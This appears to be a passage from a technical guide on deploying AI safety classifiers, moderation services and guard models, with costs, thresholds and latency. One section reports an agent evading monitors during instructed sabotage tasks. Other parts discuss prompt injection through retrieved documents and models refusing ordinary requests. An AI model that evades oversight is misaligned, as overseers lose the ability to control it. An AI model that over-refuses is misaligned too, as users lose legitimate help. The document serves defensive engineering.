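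Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. The last-generation system in the table refused 0.073% of production requests, so the drop from that system is about a third. The production system also refuses more than either of the two systems before it.

The vulnerability column is based on very few discoveries: 13 for the previous generation, then two, five and one. If discoveries happen at random, one in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the previous generation's measured rate. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds. The large saving in computing is hard to dispute, but the evidence for the robustness ranking is only suggestive.

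### OpenAI's monitor and Fable 5's

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also uses two stages on every conversation, but the first stage has the easier task of deciding only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of these topical classifiers are the older kind used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, while others work on activations. A flag from any of them triggers the second stage, a reasoning model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It determines which part of a threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

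A first stage that filters by topic should miss fewer attacks, because an attacker can disguise a purpose more easily than a subject, but it also escalates every innocent question on that subject. If 3% of a general chat app's traffic touches on biology or security, the share of traffic escalated, f, is at least 0.03 and the cascade uses little compute. At a company that sells software to laboratories, f is close to 1 and the first stage saves almost no compute. Anthropic's probe flags suspicious exchanges instead of a subject, which is harder to do accurately but can keep f low for such a customer.

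A taxonomy also gives OpenAI more information than a score, because the category identifies the kind of help an answer contains. OpenAI can then, for example, block chained exploit development only for users outside its trusted access programme.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When one fires, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the answer ends; otherwise, the text continues. OpenAI first used this system with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra.

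Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard closely follows Anthropic's research design. According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system bases its decision on both verdicts. Anthropic started with a set of exchanges that broke its cyber rules, varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

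Anthropic ran the classifiers on ExploitBench, a test in which the model tries to build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average. A block in a chat usually comes before or during one answer, but an agent may already have done a lot of work by the time the pattern is clear. Anthropic doesn't report how useful the turns before the flag would be to an attacker.

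The two companies test on different material, so their system cards can't settle which design catches more.

### Holding the text or releasing it

A deployer with an output classifier has to decide when the user sees the text. A model that writes 60 tokens per second takes ten seconds to write a 600-token answer. If the deployer holds the answer until the classifier has read all of it, the user waits at least ten seconds to see any text. If the deployer shows each token as the model writes it, the user can start reading at once, but 480 tokens will already be on the screen if the classifier blocks the answer after eight seconds.

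Scoring the text as it streams avoids the long wait for a complete answer but makes the judgement harder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight output classifier, lists two new kinds of error. The classifier can stop an answer that looks bad at first but would have stayed harmless, or it can correctly recognise harm only after the user has read it.

*HaloGuard 2.0* also describes a problem with the training data. In most collections of harmful answers, nearly every answer is harmful from its first token. A classifier can therefore score well by judging only the request, but it would then fail on a long answer that turns dangerous halfway through. To find out whether the classifier uses the answer, a developer needs training and test examples that begin harmlessly and become harmful later.

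Holding each token until a probe has scored it delays the output far less than holding the whole answer. Alfano and colleagues tested per-token scoring on Beam running on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice, and the system produced 4.8% less text overall. Giving the probe its own fifth GPU cut that loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe, because the system used five GPUs instead of four. Sharing the existing GPUs looks better unless speed matters more than money.

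OpenAI's pause is a compromise between the two. Most users get text at normal speed, and only answers that trigger an activation classifier wait for the slower check. If an innocent user's answer triggers the classifier, the user sees a short interruption instead of a refusal.

A probe that checks every token can still raise the alarm too late, because it has to detect the harm first. At the 5% setting, the Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, but it raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in about 66% of the 2,828 test conversations that contained harm. The alarm came later in 28% of those conversations, and the probe raised no alarm in 6%.

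Late alarms matter more for agents than for chat, because an agent may already have run a command and changed something, while a chat user may have learned little from the first few sentences of a blocked answer. A deployer can reduce this risk by streaming the agent's text without delay but holding each command until the classifier has checked it.

The software around the classifier also has to work. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag from the classifier, so one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

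### Why a probe fits only one model

A text classifier can move to a new model unchanged because it reads words, but a probe's learned weights refer to positions in one model's list of activations. The Beam probe, for example, takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of the model's middle layers. A new model may have a different number of activations there, and even if the number is the same, a given position will generally mean something different, so the old weights would produce a meaningless score.

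OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Anthropic also trained a new probe when it wanted people to attack Fable 5's safeguards on the older Opus 4.8, using the same data and keeping the text classifier. Developers can reuse the labelled conversations, which are the expensive part, and only have to run them through the new model and fit the probe again.

Fitting a probe takes little compute, but it isn't automatic. The Beam probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but Alfano and colleagues compared 648 configurations of six designs to choose the layer, the smoothing and other settings for their tests. They also had to reset the thresholds for each configuration. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a company that offers it should check that its probes still work on the fine-tuned models.

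Changing the policy also means retraining the probe. The Beam probe enforces one fixed set of cybersecurity rules, whereas a deployer can give a prompted language model new instructions and use it the same day. Alfano and colleagues would like to build probes that accept instructions, but they haven't done so yet.

In their comparison with text monitors, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agentic conversations, while Kimi K3, a large language model with the policy in its prompt, caught 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the same judging procedure produced both its training labels and the test labels, and Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. On short, isolated requests, the text monitors did better when few false alarms were allowed. A probe may therefore add little accuracy for a deployer whose users mostly ask single questions, although it would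 still use less computing power.

### Watching the agent as well as the user

The classifiers described so far are meant to catch users who want something forbidden, but an agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. Suppose an employee tells a coding agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes a customer database. A misuse classifier would have nothing to flag, because the request was innocent. If the employee had instead asked for malware and the agent had written it, the misuse classifier should flag it, but there would be no disobedience to detect.

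OpenAI therefore runs a second system for Astra, called misalignment monitoring. It checks the agent's chain of thought, actions and conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring covers all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

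The response differs too, because here the user is the possible victim. When the monitor finds a serious problem, it can pause the conversation. In some products the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether it may continue. That wouldn't make sense for misuse monitoring, where the user is the suspect. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams.

The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it steps in. For API requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can still raise an alert, but it can't link the requests into one history or pause the agent. The older Chat Completions API has no such monitoring for Astra, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

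Evasion is a different problem when a monitor is watching for a misaligned agent, because the agent would write much of the evidence itself, including the chain of thought. A user trying to evade a misuse monitor has to work from outside the system, usually without seeing the monitor's scores. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught. Without such instructions, it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI hasn't found it hiding its reasoning in unrelated text. A probe on the activations might be harder for an agent to deceive than a monitor that reads its reasoning, but Alfano and colleagues tested their probe only against misuse by people.

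## Using moderation services and open guard models

A company that builds on someone else's model can't attach a probe to it or retrain its refusals, and fine-tuning is becoming harder to get. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs there from January 6, 2027. A company in this position can still check the text that goes into and comes out of the model. It can send that text to a moderation service, which is a classifier that another company hosts, or run an open guard model, which is a classifier whose weights anyone can download.

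Moderation services look mainly for abuse, sexual content, violence and self-harm, whereas the developers' own classifiers concentrate on weapons and hacking. The company will usually have rules of its own too. Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant that answers questions about orders and medicines. The pharmacy doesn't want it to help a customer plan an overdose, and it doesn't want it to recommend doses for children. Each exchange takes four steps:

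1. The pharmacy's software sends the customer's message to the moderation service.
2. If the result is below the pharmacy's threshold, the software passes the message to the model.
3. The software sends the model's answer to the service.
4. The customer sees the answer, or a prepared message if the answer failed the check.

The large cloud providers do some of this for their customers. By default, Microsoft's Azure filters what goes into and comes out of the models it hosts. Amazon checks the question first on its Bedrock service, then checks the answer and replaces it with a prepared message if it fails. Google sells a similar service called Model Armor. OpenAI lets a customer request moderation scores along with the model's answer, but the model writes the answer even if the question scores badly. The pharmacy then has to check the scores for both the question and the answer before it shows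 anything.

### What the services return

The table compares three services. It draws on OpenAI's moderation guide and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* as of November 2026, and on undated documentation such as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Older facts appear with their dates.

| | OpenAI moderation | Azure content filters | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 13, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; optional checks for jailbreaks, copied text and more | Six, including hate, insults, sexual content, violence and prompt attacks; also topics that the customer defines |
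| Result | A score from 0 to 1 for each category, and a yes-or-no flag | Severity: safe, low, medium or high | Confidence: none, low, medium or high |
| Who sets the threshold | The customer, in its own code | The customer, but Microsoft must approve switching a filter off | The customer, who can also switch a filter off |
| Price | Free | The standalone service bills per record of up to 1,000 characters (2024) | $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters (December 2024) |
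| Languages | More accurate than its predecessor across 40 languages (2024) | Trained and tested on eight | Three on the Classic tier, more than 60 on Standard |
| Streamed answers | Scores arrive after the whole answer | Azure holds text until checked, or releases it at once and checks it afterwards | AWS offers the same two modes |

The Bedrock figure comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Prices vary by region, and in AWS's separate European Sovereign Cloud the same number of units cost about €0.26 on the Classic tier in July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. AWS charges separately for each type of check, so a pharmacy that uses both content filters and its own forbidden topics pays twice for the same text.

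The language figures are a poor guide to accuracy in any one language. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Arabic and Vietnamese as "optimized and supported", and Turkish, Urdu and Welsh as only "supported". Microsoft warns that accuracy and false positives may vary outside the eight languages it has tested: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. A pharmacy with many Turkish-speaking customers would need to test either service in Turkish before relying on it.

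Published accuracy figures can also be low. For an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI reported that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score combines how much of the hateful content the model finds with how many of its flags are correct, and a perfect model would score 1.

### "High" on one service is "Low" on another

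Azure and Bedrock both offer filter settings called Low, Medium and High, but with opposite meanings. On Azure, the setting is the severity at which the filter starts to act, so High flags only the worst content. On Bedrock, the setting is the strength of the filter, so High blocks anything the classifier considers harmful, even with low confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A team that copied a High setting from Bedrock to Azure would therefore get the most lenient of the three settings instead of the strictest.

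Microsoft's documentation adds to the confusion. It describes Azure's settings correctly, then calls Low the "least restrictive" and High the "most restrictive", which is backwards. This could hurt the pharmacy's customers. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting, Medium, lets that message through. If the pharmacy chose Low because it wanted a lenient filter, the message would be blocked.

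The two scales also measure different things. Severity is how bad the content is, and confidence is how sure the classifier is that the content belongs in the category. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, so Azure's default allows it. Bedrock's classifier, which grades confidence, could be almost certain that the same sentence is abusive, in which case even its weakest active setting would block it.

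In the calculation that weighed harmful answers against false blocks, confidence corresponds roughly to h, the probability of harm, and severity to M, the size of that harm. A deployer ideally wants both. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns numerical scores for each. The pharmacy could then block a possible suicide plan at moderate confidence while only logging an obvious but mild insult. The interface leaves that decision to the customer and "doesn't block, pass, or redact content", according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*.

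### Finding a threshold for each service

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library hides the difference between the scales by putting several moderation services behind one interface that returns a single score. For OpenAI, that score comes from the category probabilities, according to *OpenAI Moderation* in the library's documentation. For Azure, the library takes the severity across categories and scales it to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means an even chance of harm with OpenAI, but harm halfway up the severity scale with Azure. A company that switched provider and kept the same threshold would unintentionally change its moderation policy.

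Two services that both report confidence can't share a threshold either, because their models learned from different examples and define the categories differently. The pharmacy can set each threshold from its own traffic instead. It chooses the share a of harmless messages that it is willing to block, collects n harmless messages, and finds the threshold t for which

(number of harmless messages scoring t or higher) / n = a

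With 10,000 harmless messages and a 0.5% limit on false blocks, the pharmacy sets the threshold at the 50th highest score. That might be 0.31 on one service and 0.82 on the other. A shared threshold of 0.5 would then block fewer harmless messages than the limit allows on the first service and more on the second. Once each service has its own threshold, the pharmacy can compare how many harmful messages each one catches at the same rate of false blocks.

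The pharmacy needs a separate threshold for each category, since blocking a question about an overdose has different consequences from blocking a rude complaint. It also needs more than 200 messages, because a 0.5% limit on 200 amounts to a single message, and one odd sentence could decide the threshold.

### When the answer to a dangerous question gets blocked

OpenAI warns that a refusal or other careful answer can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content. Suppose a customer writes to a pharmacy's assistant that they have taken too many tablets, and the model replies with advice to call an ambulance and an explanation of why the overdose is dangerous. If the output check blocks that reply, the customer gets a generic apology in an emergency. The pharmacy should route self-harm flags to a prepared message with emergency numbers or to a trained member of staff.

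On Azure, the pharmacy's software has to write that message itself. Azure returns an error with the code 400 for a blocked question. For a blocked answer, it normally returns empty text, with the field finish_reason set to "content_filter". Software that doesn't handle these cases may show the customer an error page or a blank reply.

These signals also help identify the cause of a wrong refusal. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a customer on Microsoft's support forum complained that the service kept refusing ordinary requests, including booking medical appointments, although the violence and self-harm filters were at their lowest blocking level. The service returned a polite sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", rather than a filter error. That suggests the model was over-refusing, which no filter setting can change.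 Rewriting the system prompt or choosing another model would be a better first attempt.

### Rate limits, streaming and stored text

OpenAI's moderation service is free but rate-limited. In May 2026, the *omni-moderation* page listed limits of 500 requests per minute, 10,000 tokens per minute and 10,000 requests per day for the lowest paid tier. If a typical question has 50 tokens and an answer has 250, the token limit allows about 33 exchanges to be checked per minute, though the request limit would allow 250. The highest tier, at 500,000 tokens per minute, allows about 1,670.

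Checking each message alone stays within those limits, but it misses meaning that depends on earlier messages. "And how many would it take?" is harmless after a question about loyalty points but alarming after a conversation about despair. Sending the whole conversation solves this, but by the tenth exchange one check takes about 3,000 tokens, so the lowest paid tier allows only three checks per minute. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails がクロスリージョン推論をサポートしました* (たかくに, 2025) lists a default limit of 25 guardrail requests per second in Tokyo.

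If the pharmacy uses the scores that come with OpenAI's answers, it has to wait for the complete answer before checking any of it. It could instead split the stream into paragraphs and send each one to the standalone service, but this takes more requests. By default, Azure and Bedrock hold text in chunks and check each chunk before the user sees it. Both can also release the text immediately and check it in the background.

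Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that the background check will report a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs. At 60 tokens per second and roughly four characters per token, that is about four seconds of text on the customer's screen. The pharmacy's app can delete the text afterwards, but the customer may already have read it. In 2023, Microsoft allowed this mode only for approved customers, but now anyone can switch it on. Microsoft charges for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. Bedrock can't mask personal data when it checks in the background, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

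Customers often include medical information when they write to a pharmacy, so the pharmacy needs to know who keeps their messages. OpenAI's standalone moderation service stores nothing. Its main interfaces for generating answers keep abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the messages, for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI customers with approval can have their content excluded from these logs. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for filtering, but it monitors for abuse separately.

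An assistant that uses tools needs more checks than the four steps above. The input check doesn't cover documents the assistant looks up, so it can't catch a prompt injection in them. OpenAI's inline moderation covers the data a model sends to a tool and the results that come back, but not the tool's name or description. Microsoft has a preview feature that can scan tool calls and results for agents built on its platform. However, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If the pharmacy writes a new guardrail for its agent and leaves out tool calls, those calls go unchecked.

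### When the service is slow or down

The pharmacy's software needs a limit on how long it waits for a result. If none arrives in time, whether the service is slow or broken, the software must either fail open, which means sending the text through unchecked, or fail closed, which means blocking it.

Azure's filters fail open, meaning that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes with the usual success code and an ordinary answer. The only sign is an error message in the content_filter_results field. Software that checks only for blocked answers will treat this one as having passed the filter. Microsoft advises customers to check for the error, but a company that wants to fail closed, withholding any answer that wasn't filtered, has to write that rule itself.

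OpenAI returns an error instead of moderation scores when a check can't finish. Its Python example stops the program at that point, so a developer who copies it gets a system that fails closed, perhaps without having considered whether it should.

Suppose the pharmacy handles 100,000 exchanges per month and the check fails in one of every 1,000. The software can either fail closed, leaving 100 customers without an answer, or fail open, sending 100 answers unchecked. If the filter would normally block one answer in 5,000, the chance that at least one of those 100 is harmful is about 2%. Failing open looks sensible for questions about delivery times.

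The estimate assumes that failures and harmful requests are unrelated, but an attacker can keep trying until the filter goes down, or send very long messages to try to make the check time out. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by limiting message length and retrying failed checks. It can also fail open for questions about opening hours, fail closed for questions about medicines, and never let the agent issue a refund or change a prescription order while checks are unavailable. A small guard model on the pharmacy's own servers, with its own threshold, could take over during an outage.

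### When the service changes without notice

A moderation service can also change while it seems to be working normally. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that rules based on the scores may need to be recalibrated. If a new version gives slightly higher scores for self-harm, a threshold that used to block 0.5% of harmless messages might block 2%. The pharmacy's code would not have changed, and the first sign might be complaints from customers.

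OpenAI's documentation lists "omni-moderation-latest", which follows upgrades, and a dated version that stays fixed. In May 2026, the only dated version was from September 2024, when OpenAI launched the model (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The pharmacy can use the dated version and switch after testing the next one. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice by email before it retires a generally available model, but this doesn't cover changes in scores under the "latest" name.

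AWS lets customers decide when to move to the Standard tier of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which it introduced in 2025. Classic remained the default and kept the existing behaviour, according to *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). AWS suggests moving noncritical work first.

Every day, the pharmacy can run the same few hundred saved messages through whichever service it uses. If the scores differ from the previous day's, the service has changed.

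### Running a guard model

A company that downloads a guard model gets a classifier that changes only when the company changes it. Customers' messages stay on the company's own servers, and no other company sets the rate limit. But the company has to pay for the hardware and keep it running.

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations according to a set list of hazards. Its input contains the list and the conversation, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the code of any category that the text violates. To get a score instead of a verdict, the deployer can read the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

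score = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. The deployer then uses its own messages to choose a threshold, as it would with a hosted service.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models, applies a policy that the deployer writes in ordinary language and sends with every message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. Its reasoning can help the deployer find ambiguous rules, but may not accurately describe how the model reached the verdict.

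The difference matters most when the rules change. Suppose the pharmacy used to forbid all dosing advice, but now wants the assistant to repeat the maximum adult dose from a medicine's leaflet while still refusing to give doses for children.

With OpenAI's moderation service, the pharmacy can't express this rule, because no category covers doses and the pharmacy can only adjust thresholds for existing categories. On Bedrock, it can rewrite the definition of a forbidden topic, within 200 characters on the Classic tier or 1,000 on Standard. With Llama Guard, it can add a category to the list in the prompt, but such a fine distinction would probably require labelled examples and fine-tuning, then a new threshold. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it edits two sentences of the policy, reruns its saved test messages and can start using the new rule the same day.

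That flexibility adds time to every request. If the model writes 150 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second, the check adds a second and a half, while a fixed-category model writes only a word or two. The check may also be less accurate. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, as the Beam probe did against Kimi K3 on long conversations.

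The pharmacy could therefore start with gpt-oss-safeguard while its rules are still changing, and save the cases that staff have reviewed. Once it has enough reviewed cases, it can use them to train a small classifier to apply the settled rules, and send only the messages the classifier is unsure about to gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slower.

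## Working out cost, delay and false blocks

Removal and refusal training cost most before the first user arrives, while a classifier costs a little on every request. To compare them, a deployer can add up what each safeguard costs over the life of one model:

total cost = T + N × r × m + N × b × F + N × a × R

- T is the one-off cost of training and testing the safeguard.
- N is the number of requests the model handles before the deployer replaces it.
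- m is the cost of running the model for one request, and r is the extra computing that the safeguard needs, as a share of m.
- b is the share of requests that are legitimate but get blocked, and F is the loss from each one, such as abandoned work or a customer who leaves.
- a is the share of requests that staff have to review, because of an alarm or an appeal, and R is the cost of one review.

A model with knowledge removed doesn't block anything, so for removal, b counts the legitimate requests that the model now answers badly.

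The formula doesn't include the harm done by requests that get through. It would therefore give a cost of zero for having no safeguard, so it is only useful for comparing safeguards that give roughly the same protection.

Testing alone can be expensive for a small company. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic paid $95,000 to the people who attacked its 2025 prototype, not including its own staff and computing costs.

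A company that rents a model may also pay for blocked requests. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 20,000-token document costs 20 cents as input. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company pays nothing if the cybersecurity classifier stops the request before the model writes anything. If the biology classifier stops it at that point, the company pays the 20 cents, plus the price of a fallback model's answer if the company uses one. When a classifier cuts off an answer partway through, the company pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the subject.

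Reviewing a mistaken block takes time for both the user and the provider. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users who keep running into mistaken blocks to send support the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. But if OpenAI wrongly blocks an end user of another company's product, it currently cannot unblock that user's identifier.

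### A break-even example

Suppose that changing the model costs $1 million more up front than building a classifier, and that each request costs one cent to run. If the two protect equally well and wrongly block equally often, the change to the model becomes cheaper once

N × m > $1 million / r

The left side is the deployer's total spending on inference over the model's life. A classifier that adds 1% to that spending breaks even at $100 million, and one that adds 24% breaks even at about $4.2 million. These percentages are close to the overheads Anthropic reported for its 2026 and 2025 classifiers, respectively.

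| | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests over the model's life | 10 million | 20 billion |
| Inference bill | $100,000 | $200 million |
| Extra up-front cost of changing the model | $1 million | $1 million |
| Running a classifier that adds 1% | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Running a classifier that adds 24% | $24,000 | $48 million |

The small deployer should choose the classifier in both cases. The large one should change the model if the classifier adds 24%, but if it adds 1%, the difference is only $1 million, which is too small to trust when the inputs are guesses. Frequent model releases are another reason to choose the classifier, because the developer has to pay to change the weights again for each new model.

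When a classifier is cheap to run, its false blocks can easily cost more than its computing. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, each false block loses $1, and one blocked user in ten appeals, which takes $2.50 of staff time. The large deployer then loses $10 million to false blocks and spends $2.5 million on appeals, compared with $2 million on running the 1% classifier. If the changed model over-refused twice as often as the classifier made false blocks, errors and appeals would cost another $12.5 million, more than any saving on computing.

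A deployer can measure some of these inputs itself, but it can't look up typical values. Developers publish prices per token, but not what a request costs them to run. No developer publishes the dollar cost of a round of refusal training or data filtering, what it loses from a false block, or what it spends on reviews. No developer publishes the share of its traffic that is harmful either, and that largely determines what share of its blocks are correct.

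### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose 100 of the small deployer's 10 million requests are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest:

- Harmful requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Legitimate requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of blocks that are right: 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

Statisticians call the last figure precision. It is low because there are about 100,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false blocks than correct ones.

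The classifier blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so it is still worth running if answering a harmful request does more than 53 times as much damage as a false block, as it easily could with weapons. But a deployer that banned users after a single block would mostly ban innocent people. OpenAI acts more slowly against its API customers. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

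Real detectors show the same effect. One of the prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa. When one input in 10 is an attack, 89% of its alarms are correct. With the same detector and threshold, that share falls to 43% when one input in 100 is an attack, and to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

AUROC, a common test score, doesn't show how many false alerts a detector will raise for each true one when attacks are rare. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so it stays the same however rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends choosing a false-block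 rate the deployed system can sustain, then measuring how many attacks of each kind the detector catches at that rate.

A second check can remove many of the false blocks. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines the 5,095 blocked requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the legitimate ones. That leaves 90 harmful and 500 legitimate requests blocked, so precision rises from 2% to about 15%, and five more harmful requests get through. The 90% may be optimistic, because the legitimate requests that reach the second classifier are the ones the first misclassified. If the second classifier cleared only half of them, precision would be about 3.5%.

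A second check also reduces the work for human reviewers. Anthropic's 2026 system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million requests would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. At five minutes each, reviewing all the escalations would take about 46,000 hours, while reviewing only the refusals would take about 420. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) cites this kind of review work as a reason to test detectors at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%.

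A deployer can also check only the requests that could do serious harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests this for fraud, where a bank might accept more false alarms before a large transfer than on routine calls. If all 100 harmful requests were among 100,000 that the deployer could pick out in advance, the original classifier would make only 50 false blocks, and about 66% of its blocks would be right. But its error rate would probably be higher on those requests, because the harmless ones would look more like harmful ones.

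### Requests, sessions, users and test sets

The 0.05% in the example is a share of requests. A deployer could instead report the share of sessions, or of users, with at least one false block. If each request has the same independent chance b of a false block, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With b at 0.05%, a session of 20 requests has about a 1% chance of at least one false block. Someone who has 30 such sessions in a month has a 26% chance. The same classifier's false-block rate could therefore be reported as 0.05%, 1% or 26%, depending on whether it is measured per request, per session or per month of use.

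In practice, false blocks are spread unevenly. If all 5,000 fell on the 3% of requests that concerned biology, 1.7% of those requests would be falsely blocked, and most other users would never see a false block.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Fable 5's safeguards fired 100 times as often.

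| | Fable 5 at launch | Classifiers in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sessions with at least one trigger | Single queries |
| Subjects | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Event | A switch to Opus 4.8, whether or not the request was harmful | A refusal, in a trial that didn't affect users |
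| Traffic | Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 |

Converting between session rates and request rates would require the number of requests and triggers in each session, which Anthropic hasn't published. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, the share of requests that triggered them could range from 0.25%, with one trigger per affected session, to 5%, with every request in those sessions triggering them. Anthropic's 87% drop in refusals also mixes units, because it compares a sample of conversations with single queries.

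A classifier can also trigger on a harmless request when it applies its policy correctly. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so the classifier may have been following the policy. A deployer working out b should still count such requests, because the user loses as much as they would from a classifier error.

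Rates are much higher on difficult test sets. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index of AI ability and refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates show which work the safeguards interrupt, but ordinary users ask few questions like these.

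The same tests show roughly how much a fallback reduces F. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, it scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. A fallback is therefore much more useful to a company with scientific customers than to one whose users rarely trigger the classifiers.

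The choice of harmless examples also affects precision. The detector with 12.2 false alerts for every true one had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless examples were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult. A deployer therefore needs a sample of its own traffic to predict its false blocks.

A deployer can't use the share of requests blocked as its false-block rate, because some blocks are correct. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber estimates the rate for its customer-facing agents. A stronger model judges a sample of conversations without seeing the classifier's decisions. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two disagree and check some where they agree. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1%. Its system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long for the classifier, and a deployer with a similar limit should count the legitimate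 prompts among them as false blocks.

Counting blocks in the logs can also understate their effect. After a conversation on Anthropic's API falls back to a weaker model, later requests that allow a fallback normally go straight to that model for about an hour, without a new block. If the fifth of 20 requests triggers a classifier, the log may show one block although the weaker model answered 16 requests. To measure the loss, the company has to count the answers each model wrote.

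### Time to the first word and to the last

Users notice both the wait for the first word and the wait for the complete answer. The timeline below is for a model that starts writing after 0.4 seconds and produces 300 tokens at 60 per second, in 15 sentences of equal length. Each check takes 0.1 seconds.

| When the check runs | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.4 s | 5.4 s |
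| Before: the model waits for an input check | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
| During: the model pauses for a check after each sentence | 0.8 s | 6.9 s |
| During: the model keeps writing while the classifier checks the last sentence | 0.8 s | 5.5 s |
| After: the user waits for a check of the whole answer | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |

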